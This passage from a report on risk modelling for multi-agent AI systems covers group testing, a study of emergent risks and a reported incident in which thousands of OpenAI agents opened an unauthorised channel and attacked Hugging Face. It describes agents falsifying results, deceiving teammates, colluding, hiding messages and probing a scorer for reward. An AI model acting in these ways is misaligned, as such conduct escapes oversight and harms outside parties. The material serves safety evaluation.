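| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices among agents, favours unwanted behaviour | Which results keep an agent in use |
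| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops | Number of rounds; memory between rounds |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or stick rigidly to bad ones | Whether agreements are binding |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | Size of the group |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers gain new routes through the group | Presence of one hostile agent |

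### A procedure for testing a group

1. Test each agent alone on its part of the work, and record its failure rate. Keep its model, instructions and tools fixed from then on.
2. Assemble the group as the company will deploy it, with the same number of agents, message channels and shared files.
3. Vary one feature of the interaction at a time, such as the network, the incentives, the authority of one agent or the mix of models.
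4. Let each run continue for many rounds, since agents may need time to react to one another, and repeat the run many times.
5. Measure an outcome for the whole group, chosen in advance, such as total refunds per customer.
6. Compare the outcome with what the single-agent rates would predict, and with the group as it was before the change.

For example, suppose a coding agent tested alone falsifies results in 6.8% of tasks, and a reviewer tested alone misses 10% of falsified reports that people wrote for the test. At these rates, the reviewer would miss 68 falsifications in 10,000 tasks. If it misses 170 when the two are tested together, it is missing 25% of the coding agent's falsifications, and the tester should find out why these are harder to catch than the ones people wrote.

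Agents in the same run influence one another, so each run counts as one observation. Ten runs of a ten-agent group provide ten observations, not a hundred.

### Fifteen risks in simulated groups

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of language-model agents for 15 risks. (The lead author, Yue Huang, is not the Yao Huang of the loss-of-control framework.) They sorted the risks into four categories:

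- Exploiting incentives: sellers keep prices high without an agreement; a few agents capture a scarce resource; agents avoid unrewarding but necessary tasks; an agent withholds or falsifies information; an agent exploits private knowledge in bargaining.
- Poor collective judgement: a majority outweighs better evidence; a supposed authority does the same.
- Failure to adapt: agents with conflicting norms never agree without an arbitrator; agents follow outdated instructions; a coordinating agent passes on an ambiguous request without asking what it means; agents duplicate work; agents abandon their roles to earn more.
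- Other risks: agents overuse a shared resource; they hide messages in ordinary text; a message changes meaning as it passes from agent to agent.

For each risk, Huang and colleagues built a simulation with fixed rules and a failure criterion set in advance. They aimed to change only the conditions of the interaction while holding roles, instructions and goals constant. The table gives some of the results.

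| Group | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | Basic instructions | Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs |
| Same | Advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Same | Same advice and a patient personality | 3 of 5 |
| Three agents divide three necessary tasks | Two tasks pay very badly | Project unfinished in 3 of 3 runs |
| One drone relays the value of sites to another | Only the first drone sees the map | 72 of 128 reports false, with some in all 8 runs |
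| Seven fast searchers and three careful checkers assess a false news story | The false story is far more popular than the correction | Wrong verdict in 6 of 10 runs |
| Five agents choose a medical treatment in turn | No mention of authority | Wrong plan in 0 of 10 runs |
| Same | Later agents learn that the agent with the wrong plan is "highly experienced" | Wrong plan in 10 of 10 runs |

The treatment experiment comes closest to the procedure above, because only one thing changed. The second agent in the chain applied the medical guidelines and reached the right plan. The third, told to act as a biased senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. A fourth agent audited the plans and a fifth made the final choice. A single remark about the third agent's experience led both to favour the wrong plan.

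Huang and colleagues call this failure deterministic, but ten runs are too few to establish that. At 95% confidence, 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and 0 out of 10 with one as high as 26%. The difference between the two conditions is still far too large to be due to chance.

The pricing result is weaker. Each unit cost the sellers 10, and the seller with the lowest price won all the sales. If all three charge 15, each earns about 1.67 per round. A seller that drops to 14 earns 4 in that round, but the others will probably follow, and soon nobody earns much. Sellers who expect ten rounds have a reason to keep prices up even without an agreement. The patient personality might strengthen that reason, but chance alone would put all three collusive runs, out of the ten with long-term advice, in the group with that personality one time in twelve. The personality also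 changes the agents themselves rather than their interaction.

What testers measure matters as much as how many runs they do. In the relay experiment, the first drone's instructions put the team's score first and its own score second. In one round, the first drone reported a site worth 2 as worth 0, and a site worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone went to the site worth 1, and the first took the site worth 2. The team still collected the two most valuable sites, so a tester who recorded only the team's score would have missed the deception.

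In another experiment, three agents each needed the same computer for a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other, which used up all the cheap hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4) and left the second unable to finish. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure of the group. It was certainly unfair, but without favours no agent would have finished, because the three first stages would have taken 18 of the cheap hours and no agent could have afforded its second stage at the higher price. Whether the favours made the group worse depends on whether the tester measures fairness or completed work. Testing this also requires a baseline without favours, which neither of the two conditions provided.

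### Safeguards that failed

Several obvious safeguards failed in these simulations. Warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough, because the agents could still gain by ignoring them and nothing in the environment stopped them. In the treatment experiment, the auditor accepted the wrong plan even though the later agents' instructions mentioned that authorities may be wrong. However, the auditor's job was to check for allergies, dosing errors and conditions that rule a treatment out completely, not to reconsider the choice of treatment, so its failure is little evidence of how an auditor with a wider brief would do.

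A third safeguard was to give the decision-maker the right opinion at the start. Ten agents debated how to repair an overheating phone. The analysts relied on customer reviews and wanted to slow the processor, while the engineers had found the real cause, a software fault. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator who began on the engineers' side switched to the analysts' side in all four runs.

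The reverse case shows why making the moderator stubborn would not solve the problem. When the moderator began with the wrong opinion and faced seven engineers, it switched to the right one in three of four runs. The moderator lacked a way to judge evidence independently of how many agents supported it. Huang and colleagues suggest weighting opinions by verifiable evidence and requiring a minority report.

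Changing the rules of the environment seems more promising than adding instructions. When each favour in the computer queue cost $80, the alliance ended after one exchange, and fewer runs resulted in a monopoly.

### Finding the interaction that failed

A company can't tell what to fix from a group-level failure rate. Ma and colleagues therefore set four conditions for attributing a failure to an interaction. The investigator must identify the point where roles meet (such as a handoff or a review), show how that point contributed to the failure, show that the company's rule was broken, and cite the recorded steps that connect them. In the refund example, the payment record would show that all four conditions are met.

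Their framework covers 13 interaction risks, and they turned some of these into five small simulated workplaces. They vary conditions such as deadlines, incentives and lines of authority, and report recurring failures across the company rules they studied. For each run, they record whether the risky interaction could arise, whether an intermediate step went wrong, whether the rule was broken, whether something stopped the failure before it did damage, whether the failure reached the final decision, and whether the task was completed.

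These records can be used to estimate conditional probabilities for a risk model. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 customers contact more than one agent, that 40 of those 400 are set to receive refunds above the cap, and that the finance department stops 30 of those refunds before payment. The probability that a customer receives an excessive payment is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.01. All 40 customers may still be satisfied, so a company that measures only completed tasks would not notice the problem.

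Ma and colleagues also use the records to fix failures. One AI agent looks for the failure in the record without knowing which risk the simulation was built to test. A second changes the workflow, perhaps by making agents check the running total before they pay, and a third reviews the change. The researchers then rerun the simulation with the same models and task to see whether the failure is gone and the agents still complete the work.

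### Agents from different organisations

A company can follow this procedure fully only if it controls the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The coding company controls both its coding agent and its reviewer, so it can change either one or the connection between them. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace where the coding agent buys components from suppliers' agents. The company can then test the whole group only if its partners take part or the marketplace provides a test version.

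In open environments, agents meet unfamiliar agents on the public internet, and no central authority sets the rules. A company can't list all the agents its own will meet, so it can't assemble the whole group for a test. The best it can do is test its agent against a range of stand-ins, including hostile agents and copies of its own agent.

Reid and colleagues' main conclusion is that control moves further from the company at each step, towards shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. They identify who can act on each hazard, and a risk model could do the same. Otherwise, an analyst might credit the company with a safeguard that only its partners can install.

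### When checkers fail together

Companies may add agents to check one another in the hope that they won't all miss the same thing. Suppose the coding company has three reviewers, each of which misses 5% of falsified results, and that faulty code enters service only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, the probability is:

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

With 200 falsified results a year, as in the earlier example, all three would miss one about every 40 years.

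Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a style of report that their training taught them to trust. That cause alone defeats all three reviewers in 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of cases. The other failures, at about 4% per reviewer, are independent and rarely coincide:

0.01 + 0.04³ = 0.010064, or about 1%

This is some 80 times the first figure, and means two complete misses a year. Engineers call it a common-cause failure.

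A fourth reviewer would cut the independent figure by a factor of 20, but the total would stay at about 1% if the shared cause affects that reviewer too. Halving the shared fraction would halve the total. The company therefore gains more from adding a reviewer with different weaknesses than from adding one with the same weaknesses.

Testing the reviewers separately can't reveal the problem, because each fails 5% of the time in both cases. The tester has to give all three the same falsified results and record which ones each reviewer misses. Out of 1,000 such results, all three reviewers would miss about 0.1 on average if their failures were independent, and ten if they had the shared cause. The test also has to include the kind of report that triggers the shared failure.

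Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, and list correlated failures among similar agents as a network effect. All the copies have the same parameters, so each one inherits the effects of any gap in the training data, flawed reward or backdoor. Different instructions and the randomness in how models choose words vary their answers somewhat, but don't change what the copies learned.

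Models with different names can also share causes, because their developers may have used much of the same web text, distilled from the same teacher model or trained against similar graders. An analyst should therefore estimate the shared fraction from joint tests rather than assume the models are independent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. The attack wasn't part of their instructions, and OpenAI had meant every agent to work in isolation. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

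OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. A random sample of all the agents would have consisted mostly of ones that never contacted the others.

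The group developed a division of labour. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. This looks like self-sacrifice, though the agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little of their budget left or believed they had already spoiled their own chances. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

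In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the incident is closest to collusion, although the agents weren't competitors. It also involved emergent agency, since the group could do things that no single member could.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the activity. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board.

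The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents worked on this problem, although OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

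The agents' motive affects which remedies would help. If they were looking for solutions, hiding the answers better might have removed the attraction. If they were trying to understand the scorer, their behaviour resembles reward-seeking and could appear wherever agents expect to be graded. METR traced messages back to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them, which is good evidence for its interpretation, but both motives may have been present.

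### What training may have contributed

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. After the incident, the company reviewed the models' reasoning from past training runs and found that, in rare cases, agents had improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents had set up an earlier message board during training in May, and the research model that drove the attack was trained while that board was available.

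In one training run that contributed to this model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, increased sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when the models generalised from the collaboration tool to situations without it.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI reviewed training records after the fact and did not compare the model with one trained without the tool. The same review found that agents in training increasingly searched their surroundings for ways round an obstacle and were sometimes rewarded for it. This could also have led them to the message board. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced such behaviour,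 and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could separate the causes with the same four-way retraining comparison as for the coding agent, but varying the collaboration tool and the rewards for getting round obstacles. Testing each version alone, as well as with access to a message board, would provide the single-agent baseline that the incident lacks.

The incident also illustrates how agents' behavior can have a common cause. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 700 participants did not make 700 independent decisions. An estimate of how often such groups form should count the whole incident as one observation.

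The investigation also had a common-cause problem, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They used it because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

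### How far simulated groups predict real ones

Simulations usually fix which agents can communicate, but the most important contact between agents in the Hugging Face incident was unplanned. A simulation of OpenAI's intended set-up would have contained only isolated agents, so it would have shown no group behaviour. Testers should therefore include a condition in which the isolation fails.

Simulated groups are also small. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised message board, and many others would join one if they found it. A group of ten has about a 1% chance of containing an agent that would start one, and a group of 1,200 has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). A tester could run the small group dozens of times without seeing the behaviour, then see it in the first large deployment. Planting a message board in the small group would at least show how many agents join.

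A model's surroundings can also change the rate. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. A rate measured in a bare research environment may therefore greatly overstate the risk to customers. But the attack happened in that bare environment, so a risk model should treat internal testing as a form of deployment with its own failure rate. A single model's tendency also isn't the same as that of a group already in contact.

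Simulations are most useful for finding mechanisms and comparing designs. The treatment experiment is a good reason to remove labels of authority from a chain of agents, but it doesn't imply that 100% of real chains with such labels will choose the wrong treatment. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well multi-agent tests match real deployments. A company can start by comparing simulated rates with its own records for common events, such as skipped checks and failures that a later step catches. If the rates differ, the simulation's estimate for rare harm is probably wrong too.

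## Joining the stages and calculating the risk

The assessments of data, rewards, single models and groups each supply a few conditional probabilities. The analyst multiplies these along every path through the network and adds the products to get a probability of harm. The following network has six yes-or-no variables. All its numbers are invented, and its letters have different meanings from those in the coding agent's network.

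- D: the training data contain a serious flaw. The probability is 0.3.
- R: the reward is flawed. The probability is 0.2, whether or not the data are flawed.
- M: the finished model has an unwanted disposition. The probability is 0.02 with neither flaw, 0.06 with only the data flaw, 0.20 with only the reward flaw and 0.35 with both.
- The developer's tests miss the disposition, with probability 0.4 if the model has it.
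- Interaction with other agents amplifies the disposition, with probability 0.25 if the tests missed it.
- Harm follows within a year, with probability 0.1 if interaction amplified the disposition.

### From two flaws to a probability of harm

The two flaws can combine in four ways, and each combination contributes to the probability of the disposition.

| Data | Reward | Probability of this combination | Probability of M in this case | Product |
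|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.0112 |
| Flawed | Sound | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0144 |
| Sound | Flawed | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.0280 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.0210 |

The products add up to P(M) = 0.0746. The later stages then reduce this figure:

P(harm) = 0.0746 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.000746

That is about one chance in 1,340 for each model the developer trains. The calculation assumes that a disposition does harm only if the tests miss it and other agents amplify it. An analyst who thinks a lone agent could also do damage would add a path for that.

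To evaluate a repair, the analyst sets the probability of the flaw to zero and recalculates.

| Repair | P(M) | P(harm) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0746 | 0.000746 | |
| Remove the data flaw | 0.0560 | 0.000560 | 25% |
| Remove the reward flaw | 0.0320 | 0.000320 | 57% |
| Remove both | 0.0200 | 0.000200 | 73% |

Making both repairs reduces the risk by less than the sum of their separate reductions. This is because the two flaws together create extra risk beyond their separate effects, and either repair alone removes it.

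Setting R to zero validly models a repair here because nothing in the network influences R. If a rushed schedule tended to cause both flaws, learning that a reward was sound would make it more likely that the data was sound too, but repairing the reward would not improve the data. Jackson and colleagues point to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose do-calculus predicts the effects of deliberate changes in such networks. A shared cause would also raise P(M), to 0.081 if the two flaws occurred together in 12% of models instead of 6%, at the same overall rates.

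The network can also help an investigator who has found the disposition look for its cause. Of the 0.0746 probability of M, 0.028 + 0.021 = 0.049 comes from cases where the reward was flawed, so the probability of a reward flaw given M is about 66%. For a data flaw it is about 47%. These add up to more than 100% because both flaws can be present. If the investigator then finds a flaw in the data, the probability of a reward flaw falls only to 59% (0.021 / 0.0354), so the reward still needs to be checked.

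### Adding a link from the reward to the tests

So far, the tests miss the disposition equally often whatever its cause. That is doubtful, because developers may build their tests around the same idea of good behaviour as the reward, and a reward-seeking model behaves well when it expects someone to grade it. Suppose that the tests miss the disposition with probability 0.7 when the reward was flawed and 0.2 when it was sound. The analyst adds an arrow from R to the tests and keeps the two cases apart:

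P(M and missed) = 0.049 × 0.7 + 0.0256 × 0.2 = 0.0394

P(harm) = 0.0394 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00099

With a sound reward, the probability of harm would be 0.032 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00016, so removing the reward flaw now cuts the risk by about 84%.

| Measure | Reduction without the arrow | Reduction with the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data flaw | 25% | 21% |
| Remove the reward flaw | 57% | 84% |
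| Halve every miss rate | 50% | 50% |

With the arrow included, improving the tests leaves three times as much risk as repairing the reward. Without it, repairing the reward looks only slightly better than improving the tests, and a developer might reasonably choose whichever was cheaper. Omitting the arrow leaves out half of what the reward repair does, which is to remove the dispositions that the tests are worst at finding. It also makes repairing the data look slightly better than it is.

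The analyst can't detect a missing link by checking the total probability of harm. If the first network had used a miss rate of 0.53, the average among models with the disposition, it would have given the same total as the second, but its figure for the reward repair would still have been 57%.

### Where real numbers could come from

Jackson and colleagues divide the inputs to a risk model into experimental data, historical data and expert judgement, and say that the best way to combine them is an open problem. The network above might use the following sources.

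| Probability | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | Audits of the developer's past datasets | Some flaws leave no sign in the text |
| Flawed reward | Secure graders, run on samples from past reward environments | A secure grader needs someone to have thought of the exploit |
| Disposition, given the flaws | Controlled training runs with neither flaw, each alone, and both | Only small models are cheap enough |
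| Missed by tests | Blind tests on models with a planted disposition | Planted dispositions may be easier to find |
| Amplified by interaction | Group simulations with and without an affected agent | Simulated groups are small and artificial |
| Harm | Incident records and expert estimates | Few incidents, unevenly reported |

To include the arrow from the reward to the tests, the developer would have to plant the disposition through data in some models and through a flawed reward in others, and record the tests' miss rate for each method. A single average would not show whether the miss rate depends on the reward.

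Incident records often omit which tools or capabilities an AI system used, even though they seem the most direct evidence of harm. Jackson and colleagues note that it can also be hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the harm and how much its users did.

A beta distribution, which describes an uncertain probability, can combine experimental results with expert judgement. Beta(*a*, *b*) acts like a record of *a* training runs that produced the disposition and *b* that didn't, and its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Suppose an expert expects a flawed reward to produce the disposition 10% of the time, and the analyst gives this opinion as much weight as ten runs. The analyst then starts with Beta(1, 9). If the developer trains 40 small models with the flawed reward and eight acquire the disposition, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 41), with a mean of 18%. The weight of ten runs is also a judgement,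 but it matters less as experiments accumulate.

### Replacing points with distributions

A single figure such as 0.000746 hides how little the analyst may know about its inputs. Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through the network:

1. The analyst gives every probability a distribution instead of a single value.
2. A program draws one value at random from each distribution.
3. It calculates the probability of harm as if those values were exact, along with the reduction from each repair.
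4. It repeats this, perhaps 100,000 times, and sorts the results. The middle 90% of them form the range to report.

An analyst can approximate the answer by hand for a simple product. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each estimate of P(M), the miss rate, the amplification rate and the harm rate is within a factor of two of the true value, and the errors are independent. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about 2^√4 = 4 either way, so the 90% range for the first network's probability of harm is about 0.0002 to 0.003. To calculate the expected loss, the analyst needs the mean of the distribution, which is about 0.0011. This is over 40% above the median because high draws raise the average more than low draws reduce it.

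The draws also need to preserve any correlation between the inputs. Suppose one expert puts both the miss rate and the amplification rate at 0.1, while another puts both at 0.5. If the program takes both values from the same expert each time, the products are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. If it chooses an expert separately for each value, half of the products are 0.05 and the average falls to 0.09. Choosing separately understates the risk because it treats a general disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist as two unrelated errors.

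A single-loop simulation like the one above shows uncertainty about the average risk, not how much actual losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues use a single loop but mention a possible extension, an inner loop that would simulate many individual years for each set of drawn values. A company that could survive a typical year but not the worst year in fifty would want the inner loop.

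### SaferAI's estimates of cyber risk

SaferAI applied this kind of simulation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of attack. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts. The nine who took part worked on one scenario, in which moderately skilled criminals hold a small company's data to ransom.

The scenario had ten quantities, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert gave 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, a range, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within the range. Experts chose their own level of confidence, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. For the probabilities, the experts estimated the chance that each step of the attack would succeed given that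 the previous one had. The AI's benchmark score was at the top of the network as a shared influence on the steps.

The researchers then fitted a distribution to each expert's figures. They used beta distributions for probabilities, and for quantities such as the ransom they used a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an outage could cost between $10,000 and $400,000 and most likely costs $50,000, the mean is about $102,000, about twice the most likely value. Experts find the most likely value easiest to estimate, but multiplying several such values together doesn't give the expected loss. The simulation took all its values from one randomly chosen expert at a time.

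Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert looked through them for implausible values. The main results were:

- With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase.
- With a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimates rose substantially again.
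- AI increased the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage per attack, in proportions that differed between scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.
- The uncertainty grew with the AI's capability in almost every scenario.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used AI. The language models' reasoning was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which had long upper tails. That difference alone would lower the average, so the fall may come partly from how the models express uncertainty.

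SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Its scenarios assume that defences stay the same, and they rely on experts' intuition to account for rare catastrophic losses. Both limitations also matter in a pipeline model, where developers change their tests in response to what they find.

Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the final outcome directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. People who estimate the total directly can account for effects that a chain of steps leaves out, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other.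 However, a single total can't show which repair would help most. An analyst with enough experts could ask for both the individual steps and the total, and investigate if the two give very different risks.

### Language models as estimators

Expert panels are slow, with SaferAI's method requiring up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single scenario. A pipeline model may need new estimates with every training run. Language models could provide these in hours, but the estimates would need to be accurate enough to use.

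SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profiles of five imaginary experts and compared its estimates for the ransomware scenario with the human experts'. For probabilities, the average difference was within 6% and the largest was 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Claude's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Claude's estimates also sometimes fell when the attacker's AI became more capable, although Claude had been told that this AI could still do everything it could before.

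Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested AI panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' rates, and asked for the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were typically off by about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average. Removing the names of the agents and benchmarks eliminated almost all of this accuracy, and restoring the agents' names brought most of it back. The panels may have relied on what they had learned about those agents in training. They would have no such knowledge of a newly trained model, so this accuracy may not extend to estimates of its dispositions.

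The panels were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Adding more imaginary experts would do little to correct this. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware scenario, two profiles running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, while the same profile running on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw a summary of one another's arguments, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore exposed to common-cause failure. An analyst should use models from several developers and take the spread from the first round, before discussion narrows it.

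Some errors come from the wording of the question. In the same scenario, the information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the AI panellists multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of the payment when a victim does pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level. The error was easy to find and correct because the models had written out their reasoning and the researchers could run the panel again.

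Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call epistemic circularity. The estimator is the same kind of technology as the system it assesses, so it may share that system's blind spots. A capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions could also bias its answers. Better accuracy on benchmarks doesn't resolve this, since a model could be accurate wherever someone can check and wrong elsewhere. The objection is weaker when the model estimates how many criminals use phishing than when it estimates the chance that a reward flaw makes a model deceptive, because the estimator may itself have been trained through a similar pipeline.

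Because few human experts are available, Jackson and colleagues call for validation and human oversight of AI estimates rather than rejection. In a pipeline model, analysts could sensibly let language models draft estimates for the later steps, such as the cost of an outage, and base P(M) and the miss rates on experiments. A human should check any estimate a model makes of the dispositions of related models.

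### Carrying results from small models to large ones

The hardest number to obtain is the probability that a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, has the disposition. A developer might train 40 small models with a flawed reward, but not 40 frontier models. The analyst therefore has to decide what results from small models imply for a far larger one. Tice and colleagues' experiments on data about AI, for example, used models with 6.9 billion parameters.

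*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes both successes and failures of such small stand-ins. In one case, developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. In another, small models no longer reliably predicted which training data was best once other training settings changed. A controlled experiment can establish that a flaw causes a disposition in small models, but experiments at a larger scale are needed to confirm that the result holds there too.

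The successes mostly concern smooth quantities or short distances:

- *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) deals with probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. Formulas fitted to the smallest models of a family predicted the probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This is one step up in size, and it concerns a monitoring tool rather than a disposition.
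- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a method that uses small models to predict whether a capability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computing. Another method extrapolates the risk of harmful answers to a thousand times as many queries. The second helps an analyst get from tests to deployment, but not from one size of model to another.
- *Position* (2025), which argues that developers should have to release small versions of their models, claims that safety measures transfer reliably to large ones. Its evidence includes adjustments to internal activity that researchers worked out on models with about a billion parameters. Transferred to larger models, they typically came within 5% to 10% of adjustments made for those models directly.

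A flaw's effect on a disposition is harder to predict from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models can already guide research on model design but have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes in research on training data. One reason is that small models are much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so a badly tuned one may give the wrong answer. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of risks that arise during training, tests models only up to 14 billion parameters and only conjectures that larger ones would not be much safer. Even whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale can be unclear, as with the poisoning studies that disagreed on whether larger models keep more or less of a planted behaviour.

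### Widening the range

There seems to be no agreed formula for the extra uncertainty, but an analyst can estimate it from past errors. The developer runs the same experiment at several model sizes, predicts the largest from the smaller ones, and records the error for each tenfold step in computing. The analyst then assumes that the error grows in proportion to the number of steps to the frontier model, and combines it with the ordinary sampling error:

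total error = √(sampling error² + (steps × error per step)²)

The calculation uses log-odds so that the range can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose again that eight of 40 small models acquire the disposition from a flawed reward. The estimate is 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds, with a sampling error of about 0.4, which gives a 90% range of 11% to 33% for small models. The frontier model uses 1,000 times as much computing, or three tenfold steps. Past predictions missed by about 0.5 in log-odds per step, which adds up to 1.5 over three steps. The total error is √(0.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.55, so the 90% range for the frontier model is 2% to 76%.

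The range is this wide because little can be inferred from the small models alone. If errors at successive steps were independent, they would partly cancel and the range would be 5% to 55%. Until someone has checked whether they are independent, the wider range is safer. Testing more small models would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the error comes from the difference in scale. One experiment on a medium-sized model, a single step below the frontier, would help much more.

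The rule still assumes gradual change. A disposition might appear only above a certain model size, or the frontier developer might use a different kind of post-training. If either is plausible, the analyst can draw a fixed share of the simulated values, say one in five, from a distribution that is not based on the small models.

### Bands and rankings

In the network with the arrow from the reward to the tests, the range of 2% to 76% replaces the value of 0.20 for a flawed reward alone. If the value for both flaws moves by the same amount in log-odds, the probability of harm runs from about 0.0002 to 0.003. Quoting 0.00099 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports, so a band such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" is more defensible.

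The ranking of the two repairs survives much better. Let x be the probability of the disposition given only a reward flaw. The analyst can compare the probability of a missed disposition after each repair:

- after removing the data flaw: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.2 × x × 0.7 = 0.0032 + 0.14x
- after removing the reward flaw: 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0064

Removing the reward flaw is the better repair if x is above about 2.3%, and 94% of the widened distribution lies above that value. The rates of amplification and harm are perhaps the least certain numbers in the network, but they don't affect the comparison because they multiply both sides equally. Without the arrow to the tests, the threshold would be 8% and the analyst could be only about 75% sure of the ranking.

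The ranking could still change if the estimated miss rates or flaw frequencies were badly wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several risk models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the expected damage but rank the possible measures in the same order, a decision-maker has good reason to trust that order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) makes a similar distinction for small models, separating decision accuracy, or whether their results favour the same option as results from large models, from the error in the predicted score. A small experiment may lead to the same choice as a large one even if it predicts the score badly.

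To decide whether a repair is worth $1 million, or whether a model is safe enough to release, the developer needs an estimate of the risk itself, not just a ranking. A single number is defensible if most of the inputs are counts from similar systems and the simulated range spans less than about a factor of ten. If most of the inputs come from judgement or extrapolation, the developer should use a band and base the decision on its upper end.

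### Software for the calculation

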